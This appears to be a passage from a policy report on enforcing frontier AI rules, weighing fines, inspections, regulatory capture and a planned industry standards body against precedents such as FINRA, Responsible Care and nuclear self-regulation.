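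Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of 20 billion and complying would cost it 50 million a year. Both figures are invented, and for simplicity a euro is worth a dollar.

| Fine | Amount | Chance of punishment at which the fine alone outweighs the cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | 600 million | Above 8.3% |
| A quarter of the EU maximum | 150 million | Above 33% |
| California maximum, one violation | 1 million | None: even certain punishment is too cheap |
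| California maximum, 20 violations | 20 million | None |

If a developer in California had a 50 percent chance of being punished for one violation, the average fine would be $500,000, so *L* would have to exceed $49.5 million to make compliance worthwhile. SB 53 therefore relies mostly on publicity, lawsuits under other laws and staff who speak up. These are more likely to work when a company's customers care about its reputation for safety.

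The EU's fines look like a much stronger deterrent, but their effect depends on the company's size and what it gains by breaking the rules. For a company with a turnover of 500 million, the maximum EU fine would be 15 million, too little to outweigh a compliance cost of 50 million even if punishment were certain. Delay can also add to the cost of complying. If proper testing held back the large developer's model for a month and lost it 300 million in sales, *C* would rise to 350 million, and the chance of a maximum fine would have to exceed 58 percent to deter it.

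An order to withdraw a model can cost a developer more than a fine. If the model earned 20 million a day, 19 days off the market would cost 380 million. A 10 percent chance of that loss would add 38 million to *L*, nearly twice California's fines for 20 violations.

Regulators can strengthen any of these terms. Legislators control the maximum fine, but inspectors can raise *p* without a new law. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to do this by building the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. These claims now rest largely on the companies' own declarations.

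### Do inspections reduce harm?

Comparing accident rates at inspected companies with those at others usually gives a misleading estimate of the effect of inspections, because inspectors tend to visit after an accident. Accident rates often return towards normal after an unusually bad year, so the visit may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by studying workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. It compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Among those chosen, the injury rate fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The study found no evidence that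 inspections reduced employment or sales, or made companies more likely to fail.

Both groups had to obey the same safety laws, so the study measures the effect of an inspection beyond that of the laws themselves. It supports funding inspectors as well as writing laws. It also weakens the objection that enforcement must lead to job losses, though a study of this size could miss small ones.

The results may not carry over fully to AI. Workplace inspectors know what an unguarded machine looks like, and injuries are common enough to count. A regulator of frontier AI would be trying to prevent disasters that may never have happened before, so it would have to count warning signs instead, such as test machines with an unapproved internet connection. But there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could visit all of them every year instead of choosing some at random.

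### Would binding rules do more harm than good?

In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Some critics expect large companies to shape the rules for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

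Sacks's concern is reasonable. A company with Anthropic's revenue can pay for evaluators and lawyers far more easily than a new competitor. A government that can block training could also use that power against a company its officials dislike. One remedy is to exempt small companies, as SB 53 does for most of its duties. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would limit federal rules to a handful of well-funded developers and end them after nine years unless Congress renewed them. States could still set stricter rules.

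An exemption doesn't stop the large companies from influencing the standards. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office already depends on choices that developers make and present as technical. For instance, when OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals of dangerous requests as successes because it assumed the model could have complied. This is a cautious choice, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report lower capabilities. Martino Lena wants the regulator to publish its own list of such decisions and make every developer explain them, so that officials can compare the answers.

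Companies have even more influence over voluntary frameworks, which they write themselves. The risk of capture is therefore a stronger reason to publish the criteria and keep regulators independent than to have no regulator.

A regulator can have too few experts to enforce its rules. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An inexperienced regulator might miss a serious fault or demand pointless work.

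Governments can hire good people, though. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting leading technical staff despite paying less than industry, and with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release. The EU can also call on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the shortage makes independence harder. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the Californian office that receives incident reports.

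The Commons committee points out that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction. The EU reaches foreign developers by regulating access to its market. Any company that offers a model there must follow the AI Act, and fines for breaking it depend on the company's worldwide turnover. Britain's market is smaller, so a developer might leave it rather than comply with similar rules. If Britain gave AISI a right of access to models and the White House again asked American companies to withhold them, the companies would have to disobey one government or the other.

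Open-weight models are even harder to control, because a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and a developer with no business in Europe may ignore a fine. Regulators can still act against companies that host such a model or sell services built on it. That would keep it out of many ordinary products but do little to stop a criminal who runs a private copy. The only fully effective control over these models comes before release, and that power belongs to the government of the country where the developer works. The Commons committee wants Britain to seek a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027, and has asked for evidence on how to get one.

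## Can the AI industry police itself?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would do some of a regulator's work without waiting for a government to act. It would be a self-regulatory body, meaning one that an industry funds or runs to set rules for its members and check that they follow them. Such bodies have a mixed record. American chemical companies that joined one cut their pollution more slowly than companies that stayed out, while American nuclear plants became much more reliable after their operators founded one.

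### From federal watchdog to private body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. It would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier", and developers would share those models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests were shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

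Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the essay, but the heads of the three leading labs wanted different kinds of regulator. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release immediately, like the one that regulates American aviation. Altman preferred a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis wanted a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers.

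Within days, the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials hoped the regulator would give developers more certainty after the government's improvised interventions that summer.

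The federal plan then stalled. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the White House had drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new rules. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Gold (2026) writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg reportedly also advised President Trump against an industry standards body.

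OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises. It would also certify auditors, which is urgent because the companies that signed the White House's Joint Commitment are due to appoint outside auditors by 31 December, possibly before the authority exists.

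The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. 李 reports that some members doubt that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has enough resources, and want to add to the tests it runs. The group had discussed possible leaders, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, METR's chief executive Beth Barnes, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

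### What FINRA has that a private body would lack

FINRA is a private organisation that brokers pay for, but most of its power comes from federal law. Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join, and more than 3,000 are members. FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers advise customers, sends examiners to check members' records, and punishes violations. In 2021, it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including a $57 million fine. It can also expel a firm or ban an individual from the industry.

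The SEC supervises FINRA. It has to approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA, and hears appeals from members that FINRA has punished. Those members can then appeal to a federal court.

| | FINRA | A purely private AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Developers could stay out or leave |
| Rules | Bind the whole trade; the SEC approves most of them | Bind members by contract; no outside approval |
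| Examinations | Members must hand over records and answer questions | Only as far as members agree |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension, or exclusion from the business | Contractual fines or expulsion, but the developer can keep selling |
| Oversight | The SEC | None |

A private body could copy FINRA's rulebook and hire equally good examiners, but it could not make membership compulsory. Because a member could resign instead of paying, the body could never impose a penalty greater than the value of membership. Suppose its approval brings a developer 30 million a year in extra business, and one of its rules costs 50 million a year to follow. The developer would do better to break the rule, even if it were certain to be caught and expelled. A broker expelled from FINRA would lose all its business with the public.

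However, legal powers don't guarantee good supervision. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business largely outside their authority. Similarly, an examiner of AI companies with authority over only released models could miss a dangerous model in internal use.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

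In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. An Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide owned the plant, and the disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Canada's chemical producers started a programme called Responsible Care the following year. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required every member to commit to its principles and to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. But members assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

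In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked. They used the federal government's register of toxic releases to follow roughly 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. Because a large refinery releases more than a small paint factory, they weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

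Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to take part, and a programme like this can attract companies that want to hide poor performance. Emissions fell across the industry during the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it called for.

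Membership was voluntary, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in two 2013 studies, using data from 1988 to 2001, and found different results for pollution and accidents.

| | Plants studied | Estimated effect of taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity-weighted pollution | 3,278 | 15.9% higher |
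| Accidents | 2,963 | 69.3% lower, or about 3 fewer a year per 100 plants |

Pollution across all the plants in the first study was falling by about 4 percent a year, so a 15.9 percent increase equals nearly four years of that decline. The accident figures imply a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3 accidents a year per 100 plants. Both estimates depend on statistical assumptions about why companies joined, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

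One plausible explanation for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies may have used the programme's advice where it also saved them money. If AI developers behaved similarly, a voluntary body might help them prevent embarrassing breakdowns in their own products but do much less about risks to outsiders.

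From the mid-2000s, the American association made the programme stricter by requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. The early results therefore don't show how well today's version works.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States is a member.

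Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at each site. The inspectors watch people work, interview them, and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The industry's chief executives learn how each other's plants scored at an annual meeting, so an executive with a poor rating has to face peers who know what it means. A poor rating also costs money, because the operators' jointly owned insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

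The political scientist Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. Federal law also makes them financially dependent on each other. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every other operator may currently have to contribute more than $150 million per reactor.

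Peer pressure had limits, though, as Rees showed with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant in detail for years, but its owner acted only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. The NRC had learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board condemning its management, and the two top executives soon left.

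The nuclear industry's performance improved. A typical American reactor had more than seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. Reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000.

These figures are weaker evidence for self-regulation than they look. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Some of the later gains had other causes. Davis and Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants to specialist companies in newly competitive electricity markets raised the plants' output by about 10 percent. INPO also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years, during which both INPO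 and the NRC had inspected the plant.

The public can't easily judge INPO's work either, because its plant reports are confidential. A campaign group sued to see reports that INPO had shared with the NRC and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. INPO argues that staff speak more frankly when their comments won't be published. This is probably true, but confidentiality leaves the public dependent on the NRC to act when INPO finds a serious problem.

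### Which conditions does AI meet?

The two industries differ in many ways, so nobody can isolate the cause from these two cases alone. Four differences seem especially important.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear power | The planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Practically none | Poor ratings before peers; higher premiums | Not set out |
| Outside oversight | None of the programme itself | NRC can close a plant | None planned |
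| Shared exposure to one company's accident | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Members | More than 100 companies | Every operator, a few dozen at the start | Three founders; others undecided |

The evidence for sanctions goes beyond the two cases. Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programmes in 2003 and found that the forest and paper industry's programme, which had expelled companies, attracted cleaner members than the others did. Hassabis expects that being designated a frontier lab "would carry significant prestige", but Responsible Care's history suggests that prestige without a real threat of expulsion may attract the wrong companies. The AI authority could gain some leverage if customers or insurers refused to deal with uncertified developers. The nuclear operators' insurer applies similar pressure by charging low-rated plants more.

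**Outside oversight.** The United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to act against a developer that ignored the authority, and federal officials have no published safety standard that the authority could ask them to enforce. The EU's AI Office comes closer, and the authority could share serious findings with it, though American companies might be reluctant to create a body that reports them to the EU.

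AI companies suffer from each other's problems to some extent. Soon after the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it got OpenAI to make significant changes before a release, Claims Journal reports. A catastrophe would bring much harsher restrictions on everyone. But a smaller accident may help competitors, because customers can switch from Claude to ChatGPT in an afternoon. When the Three Mile Island nuclear accident happened in 1979, most electricity customers couldn't change supplier, so other utilities had little to gain from it. Legislators could give AI companies a stronger shared interest in preventing accidents by making all frontier developers contribute to the damages from any one company's accident, as reactor operators do.

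**Few members.** The AI industry meets this condition better than the others. A handful of frontier developers can easily watch each other, and each has a lot to lose if the arrangement fails. But a very small body may struggle to punish anyone. If three founders paid equal shares, expelling one would cost the authority a third of its income, whereas FINRA loses very little income when it expels a broker.

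The authority's incomplete membership is a bigger problem. INPO covers every American nuclear operator, but 李 reports that the authority is not expected to assess Meta or many open-weight developers in its first round, though it might later if their models became capable enough. If the authority asked for a costly precaution, its members would lose ground to companies outside it. The same pressure leads developers to cut corners in the race models.

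Nuclear operators also had the advantage of competing very little. A utility in Ohio could show inspectors from Georgia how its control room worked without losing customers. By contrast, an Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's training systems would learn things very valuable to Anthropic. The authority would therefore need its own inspectors, and would lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that make INPO's visits effective.

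Reactor operators can also count unplanned shutdowns, a measure that everyone understands in much the same way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* emphasises that there is no settled science of assessing frontier AI. So two developers could receive different ratings for equally safe models, and the one with the lower rating would have good grounds to complain.

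### Would the rules protect the public or the incumbents?

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the state has less AI expertise than the labs, that its procedures can't keep up with new models, and that its decisions may be arbitrary. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law sets out this case in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He considers it a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority, but an incomplete one, because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly.

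Critics fear that the founders might write lenient rules that let them all carry on as before. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, Stan reports. Critics also fear the opposite, that the founders might write demanding rules that they can afford to follow and their rivals can't. In September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the dominant companies writing them. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the outcome too.

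Standards bodies have harmed competitors in this way before. In the early 1970s, Hydrolevel sold a new safety device for boilers. An executive at the market leader sat on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the boiler code, and he helped arrange an official letter implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The market leader's sales staff then showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law, although it had gained nothing from the scheme.

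Hassabis's proposal offers some protection against this. It would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are below the frontier, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. But an exempt company would come under the rules just as it caught up with the founders. Its model could then be as dangerous as theirs, so a longer exemption would be hard to justify. It would be fairer to charge fees in proportion to revenue, publish the reasons for each threshold, and let companies appeal to someone outside the industry.

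The Council on Foreign Relations likens a developer-funded testing body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate the banks' own products, and many top-rated mortgage investments later collapsed. FINRA tries to limit its members' influence by giving people from outside the industry a majority on its board, but the Council notes a concern that these public members may develop conflicts of interest over time.

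Its solution is to separate three jobs: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. AI companies would not fund the first, but they could still pay for the tools. This division is practical because writing definitions costs far less than running large tests, so charities or governments could plausibly fund that work. The planned authority would write the definitions, certify auditors and possibly do some testing, all under companies that have to meet the resulting standards.

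The Council also warns that a body with early access to every lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If the body found a new way to attack a power grid, it might have to keep that finding secret, which FINRA's examiners have never had to do. A private authority would therefore need security at least as good as that of the developers it inspects.

### How much power could a private body have?

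American courts limit how far the government can delegate its powers to private organisations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set binding working conditions for their competitors. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has survived legal challenges largely because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can overrule it. Even so, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business before any public official had considered the case.

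Congress could make membership of a private AI regulatory body compulsory, but it would probably have to put a federal agency above it with the staff and expertise to review its decisions. This weakens the argument that self-regulation spares the government from needing AI experts. The agency could manage with fewer experts than if it ran every test itself, but it would still need people who could tell when the private body was wrong.

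A purely private authority avoids this constitutional problem because it exercises no government power, but competition law restricts it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer without telling him why. The Supreme Court found that this broke competition law because the exchange had given the dealer no chance to respond. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to deny cloud computing to a developer that the authority had expelled, that developer could bring a similar case. A private body's harshest penalties are therefore the most likely to be challenged in court, so it would need to give developers clear charges and a fair hearing.

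Other countries may not accept an American body. Frazier thinks they might prefer independent evaluation to a process that the US government runs alone. The Council expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a body that American companies pay for. Both could be right, since they have different alternatives in mind.

Chinese developers would be even harder to police. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body. Hassabis would apply the tests to any frontier model sold in the United States, wherever its developer was based, but that would require a law. Under the private version of the plan, a Chinese developer such as Moonshot could ignore the standards body, and American companies could still download Moonshot's models.
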